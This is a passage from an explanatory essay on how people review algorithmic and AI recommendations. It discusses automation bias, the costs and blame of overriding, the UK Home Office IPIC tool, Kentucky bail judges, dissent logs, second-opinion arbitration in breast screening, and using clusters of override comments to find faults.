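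Other experiments give more support to having people judge before they see the algorithm's advice. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen, in which participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw the algorithm's and then decided. In another experiment, on the ingredients of meals, people who judged first handled wrong advice better, though it still misled some of them.

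Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*, because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. They don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who dislike effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

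Even when judging first doesn't improve the decision, a supervisor can use the recorded first answers to find and recheck cases where someone changed their mind.

### Making people wait

A forced delay makes reviewers wait a set time before they can see the recommendation or before they can approve it. Even a short delay adds up over many cases.

The benefit of a delay is less certain. In the pathology experiment, experts without a countdown abandoned right answers as often as experts with one, though their mistakes were smaller. The people who took longest over the emissions figures let fewer errors stand and were more accurate, but they also rejected more figures that were right. They chose their own pace, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. People who are made to wait may not use the time to check. A delay seems most worthwhile where reviewers now have only seconds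 and the file contains something they could check while they wait.

### Explanations for and against

Green warned that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong.

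Explanations seem to help when people can easily check them. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Anyone can check a path an AI draws through a maze by following the line to see whether it hits a wall, but nobody can confirm that a hotel review is fake from the suspicious words an AI highlights. The screening model's reason in Ms A's case, "irregular deposits", was similarly hard to check. A link to the three transfers on her bank statement would have let the caseworker check the claim in seconds.

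Reingold and colleagues also tried giving people an argument against the recommendation. They asked 178 people to judge whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was wrong about eight of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction. A second group also saw the words that supported it. A third saw all this plus a second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words. A fourth saw words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

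In this experiment, the supporting explanation alone did not make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. The opposing model made them significantly less likely to accept them. It also worked better than a single model's explanations for and against the prediction, so the benefit did not come just from having more to read. No group saw the opposing model's verdict without its explanation, so the verdict alone may have produced the benefit.

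Accuracy did not change significantly, which Reingold and colleagues count as a success. But if people catch more errors and their accuracy stays the same, they must also be rejecting more correct predictions. The opposing explanations probably made people more willing to override in general. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether accepting a wrong prediction does more harm than rejecting a correct one, as with the effort of typing a correction.

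An office would also need a second model whose answers differ from the first's. The two models in this study, trained on the same data, differed on only 10 per cent of the reviews in the test set. Reingold and colleagues propose ways to build models that differ more often without losing accuracy. An office could also use the disagreements it already has to decide which cases to examine for longer.

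### Training, bonuses and accountability

Warnings are easy to give, but they leave many errors in place. Reingold and colleagues told their participants that the AI was not always right, and Sele and Chugunova told theirs the algorithm's average error. Megalokonomou argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course for teachers based on that idea but has not reported results.

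Training with known errors would need to include feedback to do much good. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study saw three wrong figures in a row and showed no measurable learning, perhaps because nobody told them the figures were wrong. They also had trouble with the reporting rules, which suggests that some reviewers need training in the subject more than in the weaknesses of AI.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus had no clear effect on accuracy. The sum was small, and most people had no chance of winning it. Money also can't help someone who is already trying hard but doesn't understand the rules.

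Accountability has worked better. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants showed less automation bias than those who were accountable for neither.

Reviewers have a reason to check a recommendation before accepting it if they must be able to defend every decision, but if they have to justify only overrides, as in Poland, they have a reason to accept recommendations they doubt.

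## What it costs a reviewer to disagree

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation has to decide whether overriding it is worth the trouble. An override takes work, such as finding a reason and typing it in, and the reviewer risks blame if it turns out to be a mistake.

### Rejecting a Home Office recommendation

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what its staff should do next about people who may have no right to stay in the country. IPIC applies fixed rules to government records and does not use machine learning. One set of rules suggests moving people to digital reporting, a way of keeping in touch with the authorities while on immigration bail. Others identify people whom staff might detain when they next report, or whose details the Home Office might pass to another public body that could stop their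 benefits.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted training guides for the tool and described them in its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*. A caseworker opens a recommendation and sees tabs with the person's details, documents, family status, vulnerabilities and any barriers to removal. Some guides also tell staff to check the main casework databases. The caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

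| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None required | Compulsory choice from a menu |
| Written explanation | None required | Usually an optional box; in one version, apparently compulsory if no reason on the menu fits |
| Follow-up work | Enter the action in the main casework system | Update other systems so that the tool does not recommend the same person again |
| Time to change the decision, in most versions | 5 days | 20 days |

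Most versions also let a caseworker put a recommendation on hold, but that requires a reason too. Accepting the recommendation is therefore the only way for an unsure caseworker to avoid giving one.

The difference in effort is smaller than these rules suggest, because accepting a recommendation also creates work. A caseworker who accepts digital reporting for someone still has to set it up. Asking for reasons has a sensible purpose, which according to one guide is to find faults in the rules or the data. But the Home Office could also learn about faults from acceptances, for example if caseworkers noted that a recommendation was right although a date in the file was wrong.

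In the version used for sharing data with other public bodies, managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either. The guide tells managers to inform the team that maintains the rules if "too many cases have been rejected", without giving a number. Privacy International describes no matching instruction about too many acceptances. The instruction about rejections may be only a way to detect a broken rule, but a caseworker who knew of it could reasonably conclude that rejecting cases attracts attention.

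A related Home Office tool helped officials review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. It made agreement easier in another way, by filling in parts of the form that recorded the outcome. If that text supported the tool's recommendation, an official who disagreed would have had to rewrite it. The tool could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but not ending tracking. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023. Privacy International doubts this because a letter sent in May 2024 mentions such a tool, although the date of the review described in the letter is redacted.

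### The complaint and the regulator

Privacy International complained about both tools to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in August 2025. It argued that human involvement often seems limited, and that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. A statement on behalf of affected clients, published by Privacy International, says that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. That is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because the guides don't tell staff to give reasons when they accept, so a caseworker who had spent an hour on the file could leave the same record.

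In an earlier dispute over how much of the guides it had to publish, the Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects", according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office also said that IPIC only helps staff choose which cases to work on, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

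The regulator accepted this account and let the Home Office keep the remaining redactions. But that ruling came nine months before the complaint and concerned freedom of information, so it did not settle whether the human review satisfies data protection law. After the complaint, Greenberg reported on the technology news site DIGIT that the ICO would investigate. No ruling on the complaint had come to light by December 2026.

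The published papers don't appear to include an acceptance rate for IPIC either. The Home Office should be able to calculate one, because managers can download reports of all activity in the tool over periods of up to six months. Even with no targets, the rate could be almost anything, and staff might accept 99 per cent of recommendations without being told to.

### What a log of rejections leaves out

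Suppose one IPIC rule produces 5 wrong recommendations in every 100, and its caseworkers check every case. If they make no mistakes, they reject 5 per cent. Another rule produces 15 wrong recommendations in every 100, but its caseworkers check only one case in five and accept the rest, so they reject about 3 per cent.

Someone who read only the rejections would think the second rule was better, although the caseworkers using it let through about 12 errors in every 100 recommendations. Even if the reasons in both logs were accurate and carefully written, they would cover only the cases that somebody had checked, and the Home Office would probably spend its time fixing the wrong rule.

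If caseworkers had to give a reason for each acceptance, an auditor could compare it with the file. If a caseworker had written "no barriers to removal" and the file showed a pending asylum claim, the auditor would know the check had failed. An office could also have someone recheck a random sample of acceptances. The Home Office unit that shared data with other public bodies told inspectors it sampled 100 cases a month, according to a 2021 inspection report quoted by Privacy International. The stated aim was to make sure the rules were being applied correctly, which is narrower than checking whether each caseworker had thought about the case.

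### Judges who had to give reasons

Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations even though they had to give reasons. A state law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a risk prediction when setting bail and introduced a recommendation against money bail for defendants with a low or moderate predicted risk. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the state's criminal courts, explains that judges could always override the recommendation but had to give a reason.

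In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. But the duty to give reasons did not keep judges following the recommendation, and more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. The Intercept (2020) took these figures from a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who told its reporter that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

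Kentucky's judges differed from Polish job counsellors, who changed very few profiles when they had to justify each change. Judges are used to giving reasons, and no line manager can forbid them to depart from a recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. Judges also differ widely in how they use the same tool. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 per cent of the judges it studied followed recommendations to release less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. When judges departed from the tool, they often did so because they gave more weight to factors such as criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Officials who were all responding to the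 same compulsory box would probably not vary this much.

Professional independence is only part of the explanation, because overriding the tool to impose money bail was also safe for the judges in Kentucky. The tool considered these defendants a fairly low risk, but if one of them would have behaved well without money bail, nobody could ever prove it. If a judge had followed the recommendation and the defendant had committed a serious crime, everyone would have known who had released him. The Kentucky overrides therefore show that judges will write a reason in order to be more cautious than the tool, but they are weaker evidence that judges would do so to take a risk the tool advised against.

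The duty also failed to prevent racially unequal overrides. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, the gap in pretrial release between moderate-risk Black and white defendants was not observable before the 2011 law. A judge can give an acceptable reason in each case and still apply such reasons more readily to one group.

### A recommendation as cover

A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright tested this with the same Kentucky law. Judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011, and the way it was calculated did not change. If judges used the tool only for information, adding a recommendation should not have changed their decisions. If a recommendation also reduces the blame for a visible mistake, judges should have become more lenient when the tool advised leniency.

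Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions in the first group rose by 50 per cent relative to the second. The rise was about 40 per cent for cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Some of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk predictions until the law made them compulsory. To estimate how many had, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the prediction changes but the recommendation stays the same. The results implied that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80 per cent of cases. Even after allowing for the other 20 per cent, most of the increase was due to the recommendation. Albright also examined people charged with minor offences who had no past convictions, missed court dates or other risk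 factors. Judges could easily tell without software that these people were low-risk, yet lenient decisions in their cases rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright concludes that the results are consistent with recommendations reducing judges' liability, because some of the blame for a bad outcome goes to whoever designed the recommendation. But some judges may have become more lenient to avoid having to explain a departure in writing, a duty that can't have begun before the recommendations did. Others may have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted. The study shows that recommendations change decisions even when they add no information, but it can't fully separate the effect of reduced liability from these other motives.

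Other evidence fits the idea of cover but doesn't prove it. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing institutional pressures. Albright also cites a study by Hausman (2024) of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50 per cent after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to removing the recommendations alone.

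In an earlier study that Albright describes, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked at cases where somebody had made an arithmetic error in calculating the sentence recommended under American guidelines, making it too high or too low. These errors affected the sentences that judges imposed. A judge who follows a miscalculated recommendation may not have noticed the error. But a judge who suspects one has less reason to look into it if they can defend the sentence by pointing to the official figure.

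### Blame after a wrong override

People who reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong may face extra blame. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) tested this by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as a jury might. Each participant read a story in which an AI system advised the doctor on treatment and the doctor's decision then harmed the patient. The researchers varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual care, and whether the doctor followed the recommendation.

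When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. The researchers did not find that doctors were judged less harshly for rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care instead. Participants apparently approved of following the AI as well as of standard care, enough to offset the advantage of giving standard care when a doctor had to reject the AI's advice to do so.

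Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but one included a record of a correct warning.

Participants in such studies read a short account of a case alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. The experiments also start from a bad outcome, so they cannot show how people would judge a doctor whose override had saved a patient, though such a doctor will rarely face a jury. A doctor deciding whether to override an AI therefore has reason to worry about being sued and little prospect of public credit if the override is right.

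### Adding effort to blame

The combined effect of effort and blame can be written as a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *w* be the extra work of overriding, *b* the blame for a mistaken override and *a* the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation, all measured on the same scale. Someone who considered only these personal costs would override when:

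w + (1 − p)b < pa

Rearranging gives the level of doubt at which overriding becomes worthwhile:

p > (w + b) ÷ (a + b)

If w is 1 and both kinds of blame are 10, the reviewer would override whenever the recommendation seemed more than 55 per cent likely to be wrong. If most of the blame for accepted errors shifts to the tool, so that a falls to 4, the threshold rises to 79 per cent. The best threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes do equal harm to the person affected, so this reviewer would knowingly accept many recommendations that are probably wrong.

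The numbers are invented, and most reviewers also care whether the decision is right, which would bring their threshold closer to the best one. But the rule explains how a reviewer can be attentive, well trained and unimpressed by the tool, and still accept recommendations that are probably wrong. It also suggests that a little extra work matters most where nobody is likely to be blamed.

### How a log can deter dissent

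A dissent log can increase the blame for overriding because it makes overrides easy to find. If Ms A's savings had turned out to belong to someone else, a manager could have searched the council's log and found who paid her claim against the model's advice. The log would have no entry for a caseworker who wrongly accepted the model's advice to refuse a claim, so that caseworker would be much harder to find, especially if the claimant never appealed.

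But a reason written at the time can be a good defence. The caseworker's note about the three transfers would show that she had read the statements and had grounds for paying. Brandes cites Jennifer Cobbe's argument that English law may need a way for officials to show they did not simply adopt a system's output. A full record could help reviewers show this whether they accept or override a recommendation. Whether a log encourages or deters disagreement therefore depends on whether managers use it to examine what the reviewer knew or only how the case turned out.

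*Accountability Capture* offers some evidence of how staff respond to record-keeping in general. For the paper, Shreya Chappidi and four co-authors, including Cobbe, surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They use the title phrase for what happens when an organisation rearranges its work to produce the records that accountability requires. They took the idea from Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that people whose activities a computer tracks start to adapt their work to the tracking.

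Of the 100 respondents, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those described the changes as positive. One said staff had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Others said some staff had become less active or less focused.

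The paper adds that people may delay entries, leave things out, interpret events favourably or even falsify records, but it lists these only as possibilities. Brandes overstates the survey by citing it as evidence that some respondents described colleagues falsifying records. The nearest example the paper quotes is the mass changes before audits. The respondents came from an online panel, most had five years' experience or less, and the questions covered all kinds of records about algorithmic systems. The survey therefore can't show how often a dissent log would stop people from overriding.

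*Accountability Capture* discusses employers who track office attendance by recording when staff swipe their cards. Some employees responded by swiping in and leaving soon afterwards, and Amazon then began to require visits of at least two hours. A log of reviewers' work might go wrong in a similar way. If a benefits office judged reviewers by how long each file stayed open, they could leave files open while doing something else. If it judged them by the number of overrides, caseworkers could change the answers that produce the recommendation, as some Polish counsellors did.

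Only 18 per cent of respondents agreed that potential reuse of data was a concern for their record-keeping. It should be a concern when keeping a dissent log, because reasons collected to improve a model could later serve as evidence in a disciplinary hearing. Caseworkers who expect this will choose whichever reason on the menu is safest for them, and the engineers will learn less about what is wrong with the model.

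### Reasons for both choices

The invented figures can be used to compare three remedies, starting from the reviewer whose threshold was 79 per cent.

| Change | Extra work of overriding | Blame for a mistaken override | Blame for accepting an error | Override if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 4 | 79% |
| Reasons for both choices | 0 | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Protection for people who override | 1 | 4 | 4 | 63% |
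| Both of these | 0 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Names hidden, halving both kinds of blame | 1 | 5 | 2 | 86% |

Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides removes the difference in effort between them and gives auditors something to check, but it takes more time. A caseworker who handles 200 recommendations a week and rejects 10 writes 10 explanations if only overrides need them. Explaining all 200 at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. Many of the extra entries would probably be stock phrases or nonsense, as many were when hospital staff had to explain why they overrode drug alerts.

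Requiring an explanation for every override and 5 per cent of acceptances would mean only about 20 explanations a week, and would give an auditor some evidence about acceptances. But the caseworker would still know that an override always requires an explanation and an acceptance seldom does, so the incentive to accept would hardly change.

For the same amount of writing, the software could ask for an explanation of 10 per cent of all decisions, selected at random after the caseworker has decided. Overriding would then take no more effort than accepting. But the office would lose the written reasons for about nine in every ten overrides, which are the entries most likely to reveal a fault in the model. An office that mainly wants to repair its model should require an explanation for every override. One that suspects its staff of accepting recommendations to save effort should use the random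 sample, at least for a trial period, and see whether overrides increase.

### Protection from punishment

Employers can reduce the blame for overriding a recommendation by promising not to punish it. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this a legal duty for companies that organise work through software, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Article 10 requires these companies to have their automated decisions overseen by people with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

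The protection covers only staff who oversee decisions about platform workers, so it would not help an immigration caseworker or a doctor. It also leaves reviewers to prove that they were treated badly because of their overrides. An employer who wants to get rid of a persistent dissenter can cite slow work or a reorganisation. A dissent log could help if it showed that a reviewer's troubles began soon after a series of overrides.

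Strong protection for reviewers can harm the people whose cases they review, because some reviewers override often and are usually wrong. A manager must be able to retrain those reviewers or assign them to other work. The safest approach is to ban penalties for individual overrides made in good faith but allow managers to act on a blind recheck of a large sample of a reviewer's decisions. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. Otherwise, a reviewer could still avoid all criticism by never overriding.

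Job security alone may not be enough for reviewers to disagree freely. Judges have more of it than most reviewers, but bail judges in one American city were more likely to follow recommendations to detain when they were about to face re-election. Employment law cannot protect a doctor from a patient's lawsuit. Doctors would face less blame only if courts treated a documented, reasonable override as acceptable care even when it turned out badly.

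### Who sees the names

Restricting access to reviewers' names should make it harder to punish someone for a single override. In one version, an independent supervisor keeps the names of people who object, which protects junior staff from their own managers. But if hiding names reduces blame for every kind of mistake, reviewers also have less to fear from accepting an error. The extra work of overriding then matters more, and the threshold rises from 79 to 86 per cent, as the last row of the table shows. Experiments in which accountable participants showed less automation bias are consistent with this.

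Hiding names would therefore work better if both choices also took equal effort. When neither choice takes extra work, halving both kinds of blame leaves the threshold at 71 per cent. To lower it, the office would have to give more protection to people who override than to people who accept. For example, it could remove names from overrides before managers see them but still name people who accepted recommendations that a recheck found to be wrong. Staff might reasonably consider that unfair, and it could encourage careless overriding.

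An office also needs to know which decisions the same person made. Without that, nobody could have found that half of Poland's counsellors changed no profiles, or that some bail judges consistently did better than the tool. The office could link each reviewer's decisions by giving the reviewer a code, with the key held by someone outside the management line. In a team of four, colleagues could guess who was who, so the office could pool its results with those of other offices before anyone sees them. Local managers would then find out later than others that their own staff were accepting every recommendation.

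## What is done with recorded disagreement

Ms A benefits from her caseworker's decision as soon as the council pays her, but other claimants benefit only if someone uses the log entry. An office can use such entries in four ways.

| Use | What it needs | What staff do | Result | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the case | A recommendation and a contrary human view | Ask another person to decide | A final decision | The second person makes the same mistake as the system |
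| Watch the system | Many overrides, with reason, office and type of case | Look for clusters | A fault to investigate | Errors that everyone accepts form no cluster |
| Retrain the model | Past cases and reviewers' final decisions | Fit the model to those decisions | A model that agrees more with its reviewers | The model learns the reviewers' mistakes |
| Test the reviewers | Recommendations known to be wrong | Mix them into the queue and count those caught | An estimate of how many errors reviewers miss | A missed test harms a real person |

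### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides. The researchers simulated this by combining answers from ten existing datasets, which covered 1,229 people and tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

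The gain came from cases where the AI was right. The table applies the study's average rates to 1,000 cases, about 340 of which would produce a disagreement.

| Who settles the disagreement | Settled correctly when the AI was right (210 cases) | Settled correctly when the AI was wrong (130 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person | 149 | 61 | 210 |

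Asking a second person settled 35 more disagreements correctly but let 69 of the AI's errors through instead of 26. People often get the same cases wrong as an AI does, so a reviewer who had correctly rejected a recommendation would be overruled more than half the time. On these figures, leaving the decision with the first reviewer does less harm overall if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

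The second person's skill also matters. A first reviewer of middling ability did 9.7 points better than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third of participants broke the tie, but 3.3 points worse when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. An office could save its best people for breaking ties, but they would be busy, because 22 to 49 per cent of cases needed a second person.

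Breast screening in the UK works in a similar way. Two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, other readers settle it, a step called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI from Google, using past X-rays from about 45,600 women. Pairs of readers then arbitrated as they would in their clinics.

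Arbitration by pairs reduced false alarms, raising the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared from 88.2 per cent to 96.8 per cent. But the pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later received a diagnosis. Doctors had found only 13 of these cancers in the original screening. The other 80 were diagnosed between screenings or at the next round, three years later.

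Some of these overrides were more reasonable than they look. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks on the image with the cancer's position. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 cases, but in 36 it had marked the wrong place. A pair who rejected a mark on healthy tissue judged that mark correctly but still missed the woman's cancer.

Arbitrations rose by 53 per cent, and at one of the two centres they more than doubled. The AI still saved work because it halved the number of ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40 per cent if an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading. Final accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, within the margin the researchers had set.

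Another screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used an AI on current patients. The usual readers decided without seeing the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her case with the AI's marks on the screen. The AI could therefore cause an extra recall but could not cancel one.

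### Choosing whom to ask

An office that keeps reviewers' past decisions can also use them to predict which reviewers would disagree with a recommendation. *Doubting AI Predictions* (De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski, 2022) proposes two ways to do this. De-Arteaga and Chouldechova had earlier studied the erroneous scores in Allegheny County.

In the simpler method, the office trains a separate model of each expert. If the main system recommends refusal, the software suggests the expert whose model gives refusal the lowest probability. If every expert's model also predicts refusal, the software suggests nobody.

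The other method needs only the main system, provided that the system learned from the experts' own decisions. The software calculates what would happen if one expert's past decisions had counted slightly more in training:

influence of an expert = change in the predicted probability ÷ small increase in the weight of that expert's decisions

Suppose the council's model gives a 0.81 probability that refusing Ms A is right. Giving caseworker 118's past decisions 1 per cent more weight would lower this to 0.80, an influence of −1. The same change for caseworker 97 would raise it to 0.815, an influence of +0.5. The software would suggest caseworker 118, whose past decisions lower the probability the most.

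De-Arteaga and colleagues tested both methods on 98 sets of images from cervical examinations. Six physicians had independently judged the quality of each set, and they disagreed on 66 per cent of the sets. In those cases, the physician chosen by the influence method disagreed with the system 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for separate models. There were only about 65 disputed cases, so the two methods differed by roughly five cases. The influence method also spread requests more evenly, so no one physician would receive most of them.

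The test did not measure whether a second opinion improved anyone's decision. The method finds someone who is likely to disagree, whether or not they are right. An office that let this person decide would therefore be choosing the likely outcome in advance. It would be safer to ask them for the best argument against the recommendation, and to choose the tiebreaker by skill or at random.

### Where scarce attention should go

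A reviewer without time to check everything might start wherever the system and a person are most likely to disagree. *When Should Humans Step In?* shows why that can waste effort. It considers a document that an AI has scored on several factors, with time for a person to judge only a few of them. Under a simple linear model, the value of asking about one factor is:

value = (effect on the outcome)² × variation in human judgement that the AI's scores can't predict

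The size of the disagreement doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the council's model always overestimates a claimant's rent by £50. Caseworkers would disagree with it every time, but the council could correct the error by subtracting £50. The model might agree with caseworkers about bank deposits in most cases but differ unpredictably in the rest. A caseworker's time would then be better spent on deposits than on rent, especially if deposits often decide the claim.

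The researchers tried this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and the researchers used a few human judgements to improve a prediction of the paper's average review score. With judgements on the three best aspects, the prediction was almost as accurate as with all ten. With only two judgements, choosing the aspects with the greatest predicted disagreement made the average error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger, on a ten-point scale, than choosing by the formula. Choosing aspects at random did about as badly.

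The judgements came from old reviews, so the result shows how well a few of them reproduce past scores, but not whether decisions improve. The formula picked the same three aspects for every paper, so a fixed checklist would have done as well. It never picked ethics, because fewer than 4 per cent of reviews discussed it. The researchers therefore recommend that people always check certain factors, whether or not the formula selects them, and fully review a random sample of cases to find what selective checking misses.

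### Looking for clusters

A single override is weak evidence of a fault in the system, since any caseworker can make a mistake. If many caseworkers give the same reason for overriding it, the system is more likely to be at fault. In an invented example, four council offices each reviewed 1,000 recommended refusals in one quarter.

| Office | Overrides for "evidence misread" | Overrides for "household changed" | Other overrides | Override rate |
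|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 15 | 22 | 25 | 6.2% |
| East | 14 | 20 | 24 | 5.8% |
| South | 71 | 21 | 26 | 11.8% |
| West | 13 | 23 | 24 | 6.0% |

The council's overall rate of about 7.5 per cent would attract little attention, but the table shows that the excess is confined to one office and one reason. An analyst groups those 71 cases in South by type and finds that 64 concern people paid monthly, who make up only 330 of the office's 1,000 cases. Several caseworkers have written that the wages look too high. The cause is a file that lists monthly wages in the column for weekly wages, so someone earning £900 a month appears to earn £3,900 a month.

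The council should then recheck all 330 cases. Staff probably accepted the refusal in most of them, so the council would need co-decision records to find those claimants.

Hospitals have found faults in their alert software by reading the comments users leave when they override an alert. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two American health systems that collect each day's override comments overnight and have staff read them the next working day. One alert warned that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. A user overrode it with the comment "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol, which was missing from the software's list of beta blockers. After staff added it, the alert appeared 97 per cent less often.

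In that case, one good comment was enough. Faster feedback can also limit the damage from a fault. Someone at one of the health systems accidentally switched on an alert about antidepressants and anaesthesia for every adult patient. Users complained through a feedback button within minutes of clinics opening, and staff fixed the alert within four hours. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters.

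According to *Cranky comments*, override comments at one organisation revealed malfunctions in 26 per cent of its active alert rules. The researchers call this a minimum, and suggest that an organisation with few staff could start with comments that contain words from a list of irritable words. Reviewing comments this way depends on people writing something meaningful. There would have been little to read at the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, where most typed reasons were meaningless strings.

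A cluster of overrides can also have a cause outside the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, sorted its overrides by alert, site, department and user role. Of about 1,500 alerts, 11 produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one of these, an alert about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site.

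Technical staff found no error in the alert and no recent change to it. The dashboard had shown where and when overrides rose, but it took interviews to learn why. The hospital had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. Many nurses at the site were also new, and they considered this kind of surveillance the infection control team's job. The investigators recommended sending the alert to that team instead.

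Searching many small groups will also produce clusters by chance. With four offices, ten reasons and 20 types of case, the council has 800 combinations to check. If it investigates every count so high that it would occur by chance only 1 per cent of the time, it should expect about eight false alarms. It can reduce these by waiting to see whether a cluster persists, unless the possible harm is too serious to allow a delay.

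A fall in overrides also deserves investigation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. After the AI was introduced, radiologists disagreed less and less often with its positive results, but they continued to disagree with 2 to 3 per cent of its negative ones. The fall could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable or that they had stopped checking its positive results. Only a blind recheck of scans on which they agreed with the AI could show which explanation is right.

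### Why overrides make poor training data

An office should look for clusters of disagreement before retraining a model, because retraining can't replace fixing a data error. If the council responded to the error in South's wages by retraining the model on the caseworkers' decisions, the model would probably learn to give high wages less weight. When somebody later repaired the file, the model would recommend payments to people who really did earn too much.

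Even with good data, retraining on final decisions assumes that those decisions are right. Novak's decisions contain fewer errors than the model's recommendations, so retraining on them might improve the model, but Reid's contain more and would probably make it worse. Many of these errors are wrong recommendations that the two caseworkers accepted, and retraining would treat each one as confirmed by a human expert.

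The office could avoid that problem by training only on overrides, but then about a quarter of Novak's examples and nine in ten of Reid's would be wrong. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out over thousands of cases, but consistent ones don't. Kentucky judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often when the defendant was Black, and a model trained on their decisions could learn the same pattern from any information that correlates with race. It would then look more accurate by the usual test, because it would agree with the judges more often.

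Retraining can also remove useful disagreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a single model trained on many experts' decisions often loses the differences between those experts. Suppose two of a council's six caseworkers know that casual workers' deposits often look irregular, so they override recommended refusals based on irregular deposits, while the other four accept them. A model trained on all six caseworkers' decisions would still usually recommend refusal, and its output would not show that the two with relevant knowledge had objected.

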